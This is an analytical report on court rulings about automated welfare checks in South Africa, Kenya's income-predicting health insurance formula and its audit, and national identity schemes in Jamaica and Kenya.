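Brickhill also said that 99 percent of the roughly one million appeals a month fail, which he called a "massive red flag". The figure shows that appeals rarely help applicants, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the checks are. Most of the original decisions could have been right. But the tribunal would miss many errors even if they were common, because it consults the same kinds of records and cannot accept new evidence.

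The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case as a friend of the court, argued that a bare online rejection is not enough when someone's survival is at stake, and that each person refused needs specific reasons they can understand. Gaffley (2026), one of the Center's directors, accepts in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but wants the state to monitor them against constitutional standards.

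Gilbert Marcus, representing the Treasury, said the orders could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. Damons reports that range, while Roberts reports R93 billion to R109 billion. The lower end seems to come from the Treasury's appeal papers, which multiplied the number of recipients by the yearly grant. According to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*, the Treasury put the cost of paying 16.8 million people at the grant's current value at R70.6 billion, although that total matches the old R350 grant. Paying 18 million people an inflation-adjusted grant of about R433 a month each would cost R93.5 billion.

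The upper end probably reflects the most generous options the department considered in 2023, which the Treasury had costed. These options went up to a grant of R663 and an income limit of R1,417. A budget of R139 billion would pay R663 a month to about 17.5 million people.

These look like total costs, although Roberts describes them as additional spending. The grant already cost R35.2 billion in March 2025, so a total of R139 billion would mean about R104 billion in additional spending. Twala's order required a plan to increase the grant but set no new amount, so it did not require spending on that scale. Brickhill pointed out that the R20 increase in 2024 cost about R2 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the social assistance budget.

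### How an income check becomes a budget limit

The Treasury's figures combine a larger grant, a higher income limit and the inclusion of people the present rules exclude. Only the last is directly relevant to the cost of withdrawing the checks. If the 2021 estimate of 4.5 million wrongly rejected people still held, paying them R370 a month would cost about R20 billion a year, more than half of what the whole grant cost in 2025. At the time of the hearing, 8.5 million people received the grant. Paying it to all 18.3 million people whom the government considers poor enough to qualify would cost about R43.5 billion more a year.

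The budget has never been large enough to pay everyone who qualifies. Twala found that the state had planned for only 10.5 million recipients, and the applicants in the case said the 2024/25 budget could cover 8 million. The regulations allowed SASSA to stop paying when the money ran out, but it never had to. The government cited this as proof that the spending cap was harmless. Twala thought the money had lasted because the application rules and automated checks excluded eligible people, which kept spending under the cap.

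Refusals can also shrink the next budget. The Treasury told the High Court that it bases the budget partly on the previous year's spending. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million. The Treasury then cut the grant's allocation from R44 billion to R36 billion, and by 2024/25 it was R33.6 billion. If faulty checks hold spending down, the next budget will have less money for the people they excluded.

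A government that wants to spend less can lower the grant or tighten the income limit, and defend that choice in public and, if necessary, in court. A faulty check also saves money, but through millions of separate refusals, each of which looks like a finding about one person's bank account, so officials can present the savings as good administration. SASSA claims to have saved R1 billion in 2025/26 by flagging more than 420,000 recipients of social grants for review. For 2026/27 it aims to save R1.5 billion from no more than 350,000 reviews, a target it set without knowing how many of the people reviewed would be ineligible.

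Some of the money is saved legitimately, because even a check with no errors would turn away people who earn too much. The rest is money that the state owes under its own rules and does not pay. Withdrawing the check ends both kinds of saving, which makes it a budget question, because SASSA has the power to ignore a bank's answer but not the means to find R20 billion. Moonstone's *Court ruling on SRD grant could deepen the government’s fiscal crisis* likewise described the 2025 judgment as a blow to the Treasury's efforts to contain the cost of the grant.

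In the appeal, Marcus argued that the High Court had gone too far by directing how the government spends money. Twala had tried to avoid this by ordering plans instead of amounts, and had relied on an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that a government cannot use the lack of a budget as an excuse when it should have planned for the expense. That ruling is a good answer to the Treasury where people already qualify under the existing rules, but it is less helpful in deciding how large the grant should be.

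The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant until March 2028, and the department has drafted a permanent income support policy to replace it. But the Treasury insisted that the department wait for the judgment before seeking further approval, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The state funds the present grant one year at a time. Brenda Sibeko, a senior official in the department, told Parliament that the new policy would need a permanent place in the national budget, and that the Treasury still doubts the country can afford it.

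## Kenya's income-predicting formula for health insurance

Kenya's public health insurance scheme uses a formula to set the price for households without a payslip. The formula predicts a household's income from details such as its roof, toilet and belongings, and the household owes 2.75 percent of the predicted amount. High Court judges have ruled against the scheme, or part of it, three times since July 2024, and each time it has kept running.

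The state insurer, the Social Health Authority (SHA), predicts people's incomes because most Kenyans have no record of what they earn. About 83 percent of workers are in the informal economy, according to Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026). Under the old National Health Insurance Fund, employers deducted contributions from wages, and informal workers could join for a flat KSh500 a month, but few did. About a quarter of Kenyans had any health cover in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026). In October 2023 Parliament passed a law that replaced the old fund, made registration compulsory and based contributions on income.

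### From a household survey to a premium

The formula is a proxy means test. Margaret Grosh, a World Bank economist, helped formalise the method in the mid-1990s for countries where few households have reliable income or tax records. Statisticians usually build these tests to predict consumption rather than income, because people tend to report their spending more accurately than their earnings.

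SHA's version draws on a 2021 survey of about 17,000 households and uses 43 variables, such as the sex of the household head, the source of drinking water and whether the family owns a radio. The formula multiplies each answer by that variable's weight and adds up the results, with one set of weights for rural households and another for urban ones. The total predicts the logarithm of consumption per person. Economists often use logarithms for this because a few rich households consume far more than everyone else and would otherwise distort the weights.

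The weights come from ordinary least squares regression, which chooses them to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the predictions and the survey figures. The system is a linear regression, and anyone with the weights could work out a premium on a calculator, though Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) calls it AI.

Kenyans do not know how much weight the formula gives each variable. The government published a formula in its official gazette in March 2024 but described the variables only in general terms. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told Africa Uncensored that it "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian".

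The same outlet illustrates the calculation with an invented farming couple in Murang'a County who have two children. Owning their home adds KSh3,287 to their predicted income, a phone adds KSh2,970 and a bicycle adds KSh877. Their iron roof subtracts KSh1,710 and their well subtracts KSh781. These shilling amounts are a simplification, because in a logarithmic model each answer changes the prediction by a percentage. After all the questions, the formula predicts an income of KSh18,500, but the harvest was poor and the family makes only KSh11,000. At 2.75 percent, they owe about KSh509 a month instead of KSh303.

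### Why the poorest households pay too much

Two households with the same answers get the same prediction, roughly the average for households of that kind. Some such households consume much less than the average because of an illness, a lost job or a failed harvest that none of the 43 variables records. The very poorest households usually have both poor housing and some misfortune of this sort. Because the formula accounts only for the housing, its prediction for them is too high. For the richest households, its prediction is too low.

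The size of the error depends on R-squared, the share of the variation in consumption that the variables explain. Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the formula and got an R-squared of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. In a least squares regression, predictions shrink towards the mean by a factor of about R-squared. On average:

predicted log consumption − mean = R² × (true log consumption − mean)

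Take a rural household one log unit below the mean, which consumes about 37 percent as much as a typical rural household. Its average prediction is only 0.46 units below the mean, which is 0.54 units too high. Since exp(0.54) is about 1.7, the household pays about 1.7 times what it should. The same calculation gives these results for other households:

| True consumption, as a share of the typical household's | Premium as a multiple of the correct one, rural | Urban |
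|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 61% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 165% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 272% | 0.6 | 0.7 |

These figures are averages, based on the assumption that the relationship is roughly linear. Individual errors can be larger. In the survey data, Lighthouse Reports found an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a who sometimes skip meals for lack of food. The formula would charge them more than 2.5 times the right amount, partly because they have a covered toilet and a radio.

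Better data would reduce the error but not remove it, because no list of household traits explains all the variation in consumption. Officials could also spread the predictions out by dividing each one's distance from the mean by R-squared. The predictions would then be right on average for rich and poor households alike, but the random errors would grow too. At the rural R-squared of 0.46, the average squared error would be about 2.2 times as large.

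The minimum premium of KSh300 a month adds to the burden on the poor. It equals 2.75 percent of about KSh10,900, so a household that earns less than that a month pays more than 2.75 percent of its income, even if the formula predicts its income exactly.

### The audit of May 2026

Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian published their audit in May 2026, after more than ten months of work. In August 2025, Africa Uncensored had asked SHA for the formula, the variables and the weights. SHA did not respond until Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to. In November it released the formula and the list of variables, but not the weights.

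The reporters therefore had to estimate the weights themselves. They obtained the 2021 survey from the national statistics bureau, separated rural from urban households, and fitted the two regressions to 80 percent of each group. They then predicted consumption for the remaining 20 percent and compared the predictions with the survey's figures. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the work.

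Among the poorest households, the rebuilt formula overestimated consumption for 80 percent and was right for 16 percent. Among the wealthiest, it underestimated consumption for more than 60 percent. The poorest 40 percent of households are roughly those below the poverty line, and the formula wrongly placed 39 percent of them above that group. It misplaced more than half of the poorest quarter. Errors on this scale are normal for proxy means tests. A report for the Australian government's aid agency, cited by Lighthouse Reports, found that such tests in four countries missed between 44 and 71 percent of poor households.

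Among poor households, the formula more often misjudges those that have electricity, live in a richer county, consist mostly of women or have a head who finished secondary school. All of these traits usually go with being better off, so a poor household that has them looks richer than it is.

The audit has limits, most of which Lighthouse Reports acknowledges. SHA may clean its data or adjust the results in ways it has not disclosed, but the rebuilt formula's R-squared values are close to those in a working paper by at least one researcher who helped develop SHA's system, which suggests the reconstruction is good. People also fill in the form themselves, and those who leave out a possession may get a lower premium. SHA says it tries to prevent this by taking values from government databases.

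Another limit is noise in the survey. A household that reported an unusually bad period looks poorer in the data than it normally is, which probably accounts for part of the measured overcharging. The true errors would then be somewhat smaller than those in the table, but a family would still have to find the money for the premium during the bad period.

SHA responded on 6 May that the test is equitable and protects low-income households. Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, reports SHA's figures for what informal households are assessed to pay each month: 45 percent at KSh300 to KSh500, 47 percent at KSh501 to KSh850, 7.1 percent at KSh1,001 to KSh3,499, and 0.4 percent above KSh3,500.

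These figures show that most premiums are low in absolute terms, but they don't measure whether premiums match household income. A premium of KSh850 implies a predicted income of about KSh30,900 a month. A household that actually earns KSh15,000 would pay twice what it should and still count towards SHA's 92 percent. A formula that pulls predictions towards the average would also put very few households in the top band, but there could be equally few if most of the informal sector is poor.

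An exclusion error in this system raises a household's premium instead of refusing it a benefit. If the household cannot pay, the result can be the same, because people without paid-up cover risk large bills or being turned away by hospitals. A community health volunteer in Nairobi, whom Africa Uncensored calls Grace, said most people she registers are charged KSh650 a month. For those below the poverty line, that can be a tenth of their income or more.

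Of more than 20 million people registered by May 2026, only about 5 million paid regularly. Employers deduct contributions from salaries, so the share of informal workers who pay is probably lower than these totals imply. Some informal workers may have chosen not to pay even though they could afford to, so the totals do not measure how many people the formula priced out.

### What the government knew before the launch

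SHA had hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to evaluate the formula before the scheme started. The consultants called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". They thought the 2021 survey included too many middle-income households and too few from very poor areas, and that several economic shocks had made it out of date. They warned that without new survey data the formula was "highly likely to miscalculate means".

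No new national data was available. IDinsight proposed a two-step model that would first sort households into low, middle and high incomes, and then place each one in a narrower band. It estimated that this would improve predictions for low-income households by 7 percent, but said it could not guarantee an overall improvement. When Lighthouse Reports tested the two-step model on the 2021 survey, it did worse than the original plain regression, putting 47 percent of low-income households in the right band compared with 54 percent.

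IDinsight delivered the code at the end of September 2024, days before the launch. SHA's staff and Safaricom, the telecoms company that leads the consortium behind the scheme's technology, were responsible for putting it into operation. Neither has told the reporters whether it was used. When SHA answered in November 2025, it described the old formula.

David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, said the government had knowingly accepted the risk to poor households. He said it preferred to assess the rich correctly because rich people who were undercharged would never complain, while poor people who were overcharged could appeal. But the audit found that the rebuilt formula still undercharged most of the richest households, and an appeal only helps if someone examines it. Lighthouse Reports wrote that Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay her premium while pregnant,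 used the automated appeal line and received a refusal without reasons.

Other accounts of the period before the launch rest on unnamed sources. One source told Africa Uncensored that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had warned that the formula would not handle Kenyans' irregular earnings well. An engineer recalled that once revenue estimates came in, the government asked whether the model could be changed to raise more money. IDinsight's written warning is much firmer evidence that officials knew about the problem, and they received it before anyone had paid a premium under the new scheme.

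### The stay of September 2024

The courts had a chance to stop the scheme before it started. On 12 July 2024 three High Court judges ruled that the health insurance law and two related laws were unconstitutional (High Court of Kenya's *Aura v Cabinet Secretary, Ministry of Health & 11 others* (2024)). Their main reason was that Parliament had not properly consulted the public. The Senate, for example, had allowed one clear working day for comments on one of the bills and two for the others. The judges also objected that the insurance law made registration and payment a condition of treatment, even in emergencies. They did not examine the formula and accepted that contributions had to be compulsory.

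The judges gave Parliament 120 days to consult the public and correct the laws, and suspended the laws in the meantime. The South African order of 2014 instead suspended the ruling and left the unlawful contract in force. The Kenyan order would have stopped the scheme at once, but the judges also granted a 45-day stay. allAfrica reported that the health ministry asked Parliament for KSh100 million to carry out the consultation while it prepared an appeal.

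On 20 September the Court of Appeal of Kenya's *Cabinet Secretary, Ministry of Health v Aura & 13 others* (2024) extended the stay until it could decide the appeal. The judges called it a "forceful argument" that a state should not apply laws that a court has found unconstitutional. Against it they set a test from *Schachter v Canada*, a 1992 decision of Canada's Supreme Court on when judges should suspend a declaration of invalidity. Under that test, suspension is justified if one of three conditions holds:

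- Striking down the law with nothing in its place would endanger the public.
- Striking it down with nothing in its place would threaten the rule of law.
- The law is unconstitutional because it gives a benefit to too few people, so that striking it down would take the benefit from those who deserve it without helping those it left out.

Chief Justice Lamer, who wrote the test, offered these conditions as guidelines, not fixed rules. The first two concern a legal gap, and the Kenyan judges found that striking down the new insurance law would not leave one. The section that repealed the old fund's law would also be struck down, and the old law would come back into force.

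The judges granted the stay anyway. The new laws had been in force for nine months, and without a stay, the health sector would have to switch back to the old system, then return to the new one if the government won its appeal. The judges thought this would leave the sector in a state of "flux and uncertainty".

That is a reasonable worry, but the new insurance had not yet started. SHA was due to launch it on 1 October, eleven days after the ruling, and the old fund was not due to close until November. The state could still fall back on the old fund, whose legal basis the judges had just confirmed, so stopping the scheme was easier then than it would be at any later point.

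The judges wanted the appeal heard urgently, but it was still undecided nearly nine months later, and by then the delay was blocking other cases. In *Mweresa & 3 others v Social Health Authority & another* (2025), the petitioners argued before the High Court of Kenya that charging employees on their gross salary and everyone else on an estimate was discriminatory. On 13 June 2025 Justice Mwita called the 2.75 percent contribution "problematic" because employees pay it on income the state has already taxed, but he struck out the case, partly because the appeal might decide the same questions.

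### From the launch to the 90-day order

Three campaigners (Senator Okiya Omtatah, Eliud Matindi and the surgeon Magare Gikenyi) asked the High Court in September 2024 to stop the scheme's launch. They argued that the regulations needed to run it were not properly in place. Eastleigh Voice's *Social Health Insurance Fund roll-out to continue as court rejects halt request* reported that Justice Bahati Mwamuye refused to halt the launch. The scheme started on 1 October.

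The same judge decided the full case in March 2026. He ruled that the launch had been premature and had violated the rights to health and dignity. The government had launched the scheme on a fixed date before it had registered enough people or had working technology, and hospitals had denied some patients dialysis and cancer treatment (Gitonga (2026), in *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules*).

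He did not stop the scheme. More than 18.7 million people had enrolled by early 2025, and he thought nullifying it would do more harm than correcting it. Almost none of them had enrolled when he earlier refused to halt the launch.

Enrolment is also a poor measure of how many people depended on the system. SHA had moved the old fund's members across automatically, and many people who registered never paid regularly. Dialysis patients with cover would have been in danger if their cover had stopped overnight, and by 2026 the old fund no longer existed to take them back.

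Instead, Mwamuye issued a supervised order giving the government 90 days to file a plan that would guarantee emergency treatment for everyone and introduce fair means testing for informal workers. Capital FM's *Court rebukes govt over hurried SHIF rollout, demands quarterly progress reports* (2026) reports that he also required a clear complaints procedure and progress reports every three months for a year.

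The plan was due in mid-June 2026, and it is unclear whether the government filed it. On 6 May, about halfway through the 90 days, SHA defended the formula and promised only to refine it as more household data came in. In June Mwamuye transferred another constitutional petition about SHA to the court's Milimani division, because similar questions were already pending there (Capital FM, *High Court Transfers SHA Constitutional Petition to Milimani Division*, 2026). Kahenda's *Health reforms* reports that SHA had registered 32.2 million people by August. That is about 70 percent more than the number that had already made nullification impractical.

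The government could withdraw the formula and keep the insurance. The health minister sets contribution rates by regulation, so this would probably not need a new Act. As a rough estimate from SHA's figures, the average assessment would be about KSh670 a month if every household owed the middle of its band. Going back to the old flat rate of KSh500 would bring in the same amount if about a third more households paid.

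A flat rate, however, would raise the premium for most of the 45 percent of informal households that SHA now charges KSh500 or less, and some of those households are the poorest in the country. The audit did not compare the formula with a flat rate or any other method, so it does not show which would be fairer.

### A technology platform the state does not own

Replacing the whole system would be much harder because of the contract for the platform that handles registration, contributions and hospital claims. The health ministry awarded the KSh104.8 billion contract to a consortium of Safaricom, Konvergenz Network Solutions and Apeiro. Kenya's Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, examined the contract in a report made public in March 2025.

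She found that the consortium keeps ownership of the system, its components and all intellectual property. The Star reported that only the infrastructure would pass to the state. *State sinks Ksh.104.8B into SHA system it neither owns nor controls* (Ndungu, 2025) quotes a contract clause that also forbids the ministry and government health agencies to "access any part of the system to build a competing product or service".

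Read narrowly, that clause stops the state from copying the platform but not from building another from scratch. Both outlets describe a wider ban on developing any rival system. Even the narrow version is a serious obstacle, because the state would have to replace the platform without using it as a model. Disputes under the contract go to arbitration in London.

The consortium earns money from use of the system. The Auditor-General's report lists charges of 2.5 percent on members' contributions, 5 percent on hospitals' claims and 1.5 percent for a service that tracks and traces products. The expected total is KSh111 billion over ten years. The Auditor-General noted that no baseline survey supported this forecast and that the charge on claims would make health care more expensive. She concluded that the ministry had broken the constitution's procurement rules by choosing the supplier without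 competitive bidding.

President William Ruto denied that the government was paying KSh104 billion. He said the consortium supplies the system and the state pays only a fee for the service (Oruta (2025), in *Government is not paying Sh104 billion for SHA system*). He also said that fraudulent claims had taken almost 40 percent of the old fund's money, that the new technology would prevent this, and that there was no going back.

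Ruto's reply answers the charge that the Treasury spent the money up front, but the fees still come out of members' contributions and payments to hospitals, so the public pays for the platform over ten years instead. The arrangement also gives the consortium a strong reason to keep the system running for the full term, and it would probably seek compensation if the state ended the contract early. The promise about fraud also looks doubtful, since Africa Uncensored reports that some hospitals have been implicated in a scheme said to have cost SHA more than KSh12.7 billion.

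In March 2026 Mwamuye upheld the contract. He found gaps in paperwork and transparency, but no fraud or fundamental illegality. One of his reasons was a lack of administrative capacity. The Digital Health Agency, the state body that might have bought the platform, was not yet operating and could not have handled the project. Parliament had created the agency in one of the three laws it rushed through in October 2023.

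### The ruling on the platform's 2 percent fee

Regulations from 2025 set the platform's charge on hospital claims at 2 percent, up to KSh5,000 a claim. Gikenyi, Omtatah and Matindi challenged the charge in August 2026 and asked the High Court to suspend it until the case ended. Justice Reuben Nyakundi refused because their application lacked a sworn supporting statement (allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026)).

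In November Nyakundi ruled that the fee was unconstitutional because the government had introduced it without adequately consulting the public. Gitonga reports in *Court declares controversial SHA 2pc health levy unconstitutional* that Parliament's scrutiny of the regulations did not make up for this. Nyakundi suspended his declaration of invalidity for 120 days, so hospitals still pay the fee. The platform handles about 26,000 claims a day, and he feared that cutting off its funding at once could disrupt hospitals and patients (allAfrica).

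He ordered no refunds, because the fee had appeared in a published regulation that hospitals and officials could presume valid, and the hospitals had received a service in return. He also thought that repaying deductions on hundreds of thousands of claims would be disproportionate to a procedural fault.

During the 120 days, the government must consult the public, explain how it calculated the fee and report to the court every month. If it does not put a lawful fee in place by the deadline, around late March 2027, the charge lapses. The 2014 order on South Africa's grants contract did not provide for an automatic lapse, so the contract continued.

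## National identity schemes stopped by courts in Kenya and Jamaica

Kenyan judges kept the health insurance scheme running because they feared for patients who relied on it. A few years earlier, they had stopped a national identity scheme, and in 2019 judges in Jamaica struck down an identity law before it came into force. Hardly anyone yet needed either scheme to get paid or treated, so stopping them did little immediate harm. Both governments later came back with new schemes, and Jamaica's government now wants to require people to join before they can receive hurricane relief.

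### What Jamaica's 2017 law required

According to The Gleaner's *NIDS Timeline* (2019), Jamaica's Parliament passed the National Identification and Registration Act in November 2017 with 268 amendments and the opposition absent. The Act set up the National Identification System (NIDS), which would give every citizen, and anyone else living in Jamaica for at least six months of the year, a permanent number and an entry in a central database.

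Enrolment was compulsory, and refusing without a reasonable excuse was an offence. A conviction would not go on the person's criminal record, and courts could not jail people for failing to pay the fine. The authority had to record each person's fingerprints, facial image, eye colour, height, addresses and marital status. It could also record an iris or retina scan, vein pattern and blood type.

It also had to record the numbers that other agencies used for the same person, including the one for PATH, Jamaica's cash programme for poor families. Once every agency held the new number, the state could link all these records.

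Public bodies would have had to ask for the number or card when providing goods or services, even if the person had a valid passport or driver's licence. The law made an exception for public disasters, emergencies and other threats to health or life.

### Why the Supreme Court struck it down

Julian Robinson, general secretary of the opposition People's National Party, challenged the law. His party supported a national identity system in principle but objected to this one. The Attorney General replied that the case was premature because the Act was not yet in force and the government was still preparing regulations and a data protection law.

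In *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), the Supreme Court of Jamaica ruled on the national identity scheme before the state had enrolled anyone. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes did not accept that Robinson had to wait, because Jamaica's Charter of Rights lets people sue when a law "is likely to" violate their rights.

They used a proportionality test from the Canadian case *R v Oakes*, which puts the burden on the state. The government must show that its aim is important, that its method serves the aim, that the method limits rights as little as possible, and that the benefit justifies the harm. Everyone accepted that reliable identification was a proper aim. The government lost mainly on the method:

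- It offered no evidence that it needed so much data to identify someone.
- It gave no reason for using the criminal law except that this was its policy choice.
- It could not explain why outside organisations needed access to the database, when the authority could simply confirm a person's details for them.
- It had no evidence that passports had become unreliable, yet it wanted to make the new number a condition for getting one.

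The judges also found the safeguards too weak. No independent body would audit the authority, and a company that misused people's details could be fined at most J$500,000 (less than US$4,000 at the time). The judges held that the duty to show the number at public offices discriminated against residents, because foreigners had no similar duty.

Some of these faults were easy to fix with higher fines, an outside auditor or better evidence. The finding on compulsion was more fundamental, because the scheme assumed that everyone would enrol. But the judges did not object to a national database or a lifelong number in themselves, and Sykes found that the sections creating them did not violate the Charter.

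Sykes then considered whether to remove only the unlawful sections. He quoted *Schachter v Canada*, which treats such partial removal as normal and which Kenya's appeal judges later used in the health insurance case. The court nevertheless declared the whole Act void because the judges thought that what remained "could not stand", in Sykes's words (Jamaicans for Justice, *NIDS struck down!*, 2019).

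The ruling disrupted very little. The government had made no regulations under the Act, and Biometric Update's *Jamaica’s Constitutional Court strikes down national biometric system* reported that the government had yet to decide which biometrics to use. Jamaicans went on using their passports, driver's licences and voter cards. The authority had collected no fingerprints under the Act, so the judges did not have to decide what should happen to any.

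### A voluntary card that few people have

Jamaica's Parliament passed a replacement law in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary and dropped the penalty for not enrolling. It also created an inspectorate to monitor the identification authority, which answered one of the court's main criticisms. *The National Identification and Registration Act 2021* (Parliament of Jamaica, 2021) also includes provisions on secrecy and on a review of the Act itself.

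Jamaica issued the first cards on 15 November 2024, according to the Office of the Prime Minister's *Historic Issuing of First Batch of National Identification Cards*. By the end of 2025 the government had installed equipment in a data centre, begun work at 17 enrolment sites and digitised more than 2.2 million civil records. The Gleaner's *Almost $2 billion for NIDS project in upcoming financial year* (2026) put the 2026–27 budget at J$1.86 billion, with the Inter-American Development Bank helping to fund the project.

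Enrolment is still low. About 2,300 people signed up in April 2026, and the authority wants 100,000 enrolments by the end of the financial year in March 2027 (The Gleaner, *NIDS ID gaining traction... but privacy concerns and public trust issues persist*, 2026). To reach that target, it would have to enrol almost 8,900 people a month after April, nearly four times the April figure. Even then, fewer than 4 percent of Jamaicans would have enrolled that year.

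The 2017 law would have required people to show the card, while the present one requires public bodies to accept it. All ten members of the Jamaica Bankers Association also accept it alongside the older documents. By July the authority had investigated four reports of organisations refusing the card and said it had resolved each one quickly.

A new data exchange platform lets organisations confirm people's identity and share information about them with their consent. It partly brings back the linking of records that worried the judges, but gives people more control.

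Jamaica's government could withdraw NIDS without much disruption while so few people have the card and everyone can use another form of identification. Withdrawal would be more disruptive if people needed the card to obtain something essential.

### Hurricane relief and the new requirement

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Within two weeks the labour and social security ministry had to deny rumours that people needed identification to collect relief packages. It said food and hygiene supplies required no documents (The Gleaner, *Gov’t dismisses rumours of ID requirement for hurricane relief*, 2025).

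A year later the government decided that people must register with NIDS to get Hurricane Melissa relief. The Gleaner reported on 27 November that Jeffrey Shuttleworth, a pastor, had asked the Supreme Court to quash the decision (*RELIEF LAWSUIT*, 2026).

Prime Minister Andrew Holness said the number would prevent fraud and duplication. A unique number helps catch someone who claims twice under different documents, but it cannot stop losses inside Jamaica's disaster office, where the Auditor General had found problems with accountability, inventory and procurement. Two of the office's staff resigned during an anti-corruption investigation.

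Gavin Myers, head of the watchdog National Integrity Action, argued that demanding identification after a disaster slows relief. In RJR News' *NIA Wary Of NIDs Requirement For Receiving Hurricane Relief*, he said the requirement would add "another layer of a problem" to an agency that needed better systems for tracking its supplies.

Enrolment capacity is a practical obstacle too. If 50,000 people needed relief, registering them at April's pace would take almost 22 months. The authority has since opened more offices and has mobile units, so it can probably enrol people faster now. But Santa Cruz, a town in the badly damaged parish of St Elizabeth, was still waiting for its enrolment service in July.

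The 2017 law that the court rejected would have suspended the identification requirement during a public disaster. A relief programme a year after the storm may or may not fall within that exception, but the government has now attached a condition to the kind of help that the older, harsher law was meant to protect.

The 2019 judgment gives Shuttleworth some support but does not settle his case. Sykes objected to requiring the new number from people who already had valid identification, because he thought the only purpose could be to track them. But his ruling on compulsion concerned a criminal penalty. The government can argue that nobody has to apply for relief, though someone who has lost a roof has little choice.

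### Kenya's Huduma Namba

Kenya enrolled most of its population before its courts gave a final ruling. An amendment to the Registration of Persons Act in late 2018 created the National Integrated Identity Management System, which Kenyans call Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". The system was meant to combine the government's separate identity records in one database.

Three petitions against the scheme reached the High Court in early 2019. One petitioner, the Nubian Rights Forum, represents a minority whose ancestors came from Sudan as soldiers in the British colonial army. Officials often put Nubians through extra vetting before giving them identity cards, and people without a card would have trouble joining the scheme because it relied on existing documents. *Nubian Rights Forum et al. v. the Honourable Attorney General of Kenya*, by the Open Society Justice Initiative, a campaigning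 organisation, predicted that the scheme could exclude millions of people from services.

In April 2019 the court issued interim orders that, in the words of CIPIT's *HUDUMA NAMBA JUDGEMENT SUMMARY*, "partially permitted" the project. The government could keep registering people, but it could not force them to register or deny services to those who did not. It also had to stop collecting DNA and precise home locations.

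The orders protected people who did not want to take part but allowed the database to grow. Registration teams recorded nearly 38 million people that spring, in a country of about 48 million. Many may have registered because officials had presented registration as a duty, so the total is weak evidence of the scheme's popularity.

### The judgments of 2020 and 2021

The High Court of Kenya gave its final judgment in the petitions, *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), on 30 January 2020. The judges found that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates to identify people was intrusive and unnecessary. They allowed the rest of the scheme to continue on the condition that the government first put an adequate legal framework in place, as Cullen (2020) explains in *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system*.

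Under the ruling on DNA and location, no new paperwork could have made that collection lawful. The condition was procedural, so the government could use the fingerprints and other details it had already gathered once it had suitable rules. This was a weak remedy for the Nubian petitioners, because better data rules do not help someone who cannot get an identity card.

The government issued regulations in October 2020 and announced the rollout of Huduma cards the next month. Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates on constitutional rights, went back to court because the government had not done a data protection impact assessment. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires one before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In the assessment, an organisation describes how it will use the data, what could go wrong for people and how it will reduce those risks.

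The government argued that the Act did not apply, because the mass registration took place in spring 2019, before the Act came into force that November. On 14 October 2021 the High Court rejected this defence, quashed the decision to roll out the cards and ordered the government to carry out the assessment first (Kenya Law, 2021).

The defence deserved to fail, at least for the cards, because the government issued them a year after the Act took effect and most of the risk lay in how it would use the data from then on. An assessment made after enrolment is still a poor substitute for an earlier one, because assessors can recommend limits on how officials use the data but can no longer advise against collecting it.

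### The money and the fingerprints

The 2021 court order delayed Huduma Namba but did not end it. The government could have completed the assessment and started again. A bill introduced late that year would have given the scheme its own statute, but Parliament did not pass it. After William Ruto won the presidential election in August 2022, his government dropped Huduma Namba for its own reasons and began planning a successor.

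Reports usually put the cost at around KSh10 billion, or about KSh260 for each person registered. Some of the equipment and staff experience may have been useful later, but the people who had queued to register got little benefit, and most never received a working card.

Neither judgment ordered the government to delete the data. The 2020 ruling allowed the government to use most of what it had collected if it met the condition, and the 2021 ruling required an assessment before the scheme continued. It is unclear what happened to the records after the government abandoned the scheme.

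People cannot replace their fingerprints the way they can replace a cancelled card. In the Jamaican case, Chief Justice Sykes wrote of data theft that once someone has taken personal data "there is no 'untaking'". The same is true when a government collects the data for one purpose and then cancels the project. A full withdrawal would have included deleting the fingerprints and having an outside body confirm the deletion, or at least deciding publicly who could keep them and why.

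### Maisha Namba and two short pauses

Ruto's government introduced the successor, Maisha Namba (*maisha* means "life" in Swahili), in late 2023. The scheme gives each person one number for life, starting at birth, issues adults a new identity card with a chip, and links government records through a central population register. Officials promised not to repeat the mass registration of 2019 and planned to issue the new cards gradually, starting with people applying for their first card or replacing an old one.

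Katiba Institute sued again over the lack of a data protection impact assessment, and in December 2023 the High Court paused the rollout. If Katiba was right, the government had repeated the mistake that stopped Huduma Namba two years earlier.

The court lifted the pause in February 2024. By then, officials said, a backlog of about 600,000 identity card applications had built up. In July 2024 the court stopped the scheme again, this time at the request of Haki na Sheria, a group that works with communities in northern Kenya who struggle to get identity papers. The court lifted that order within weeks.

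These pauses left some people unable to get an identity card, which the Huduma Namba rulings had not done. In 2021 anyone who turned 18 could still apply for the ordinary card. By late 2023 the state had moved its card production to Maisha Namba, so during a pause people who had just turned 18 or had lost their card could not get one. Kenyans need a card to vote, open a bank account or register a phone line. People who still had their old cards could keep using them.

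The government had chosen to stop making the old card, and this became its best argument against a pause. If the court had let the government register people on condition that it kept printing the old card, the judges could have examined the new scheme without delaying hundreds of thousands of applications. The old equipment may have been near the end of its life, but keeping the old card in print would have cost less than running two full identity systems.

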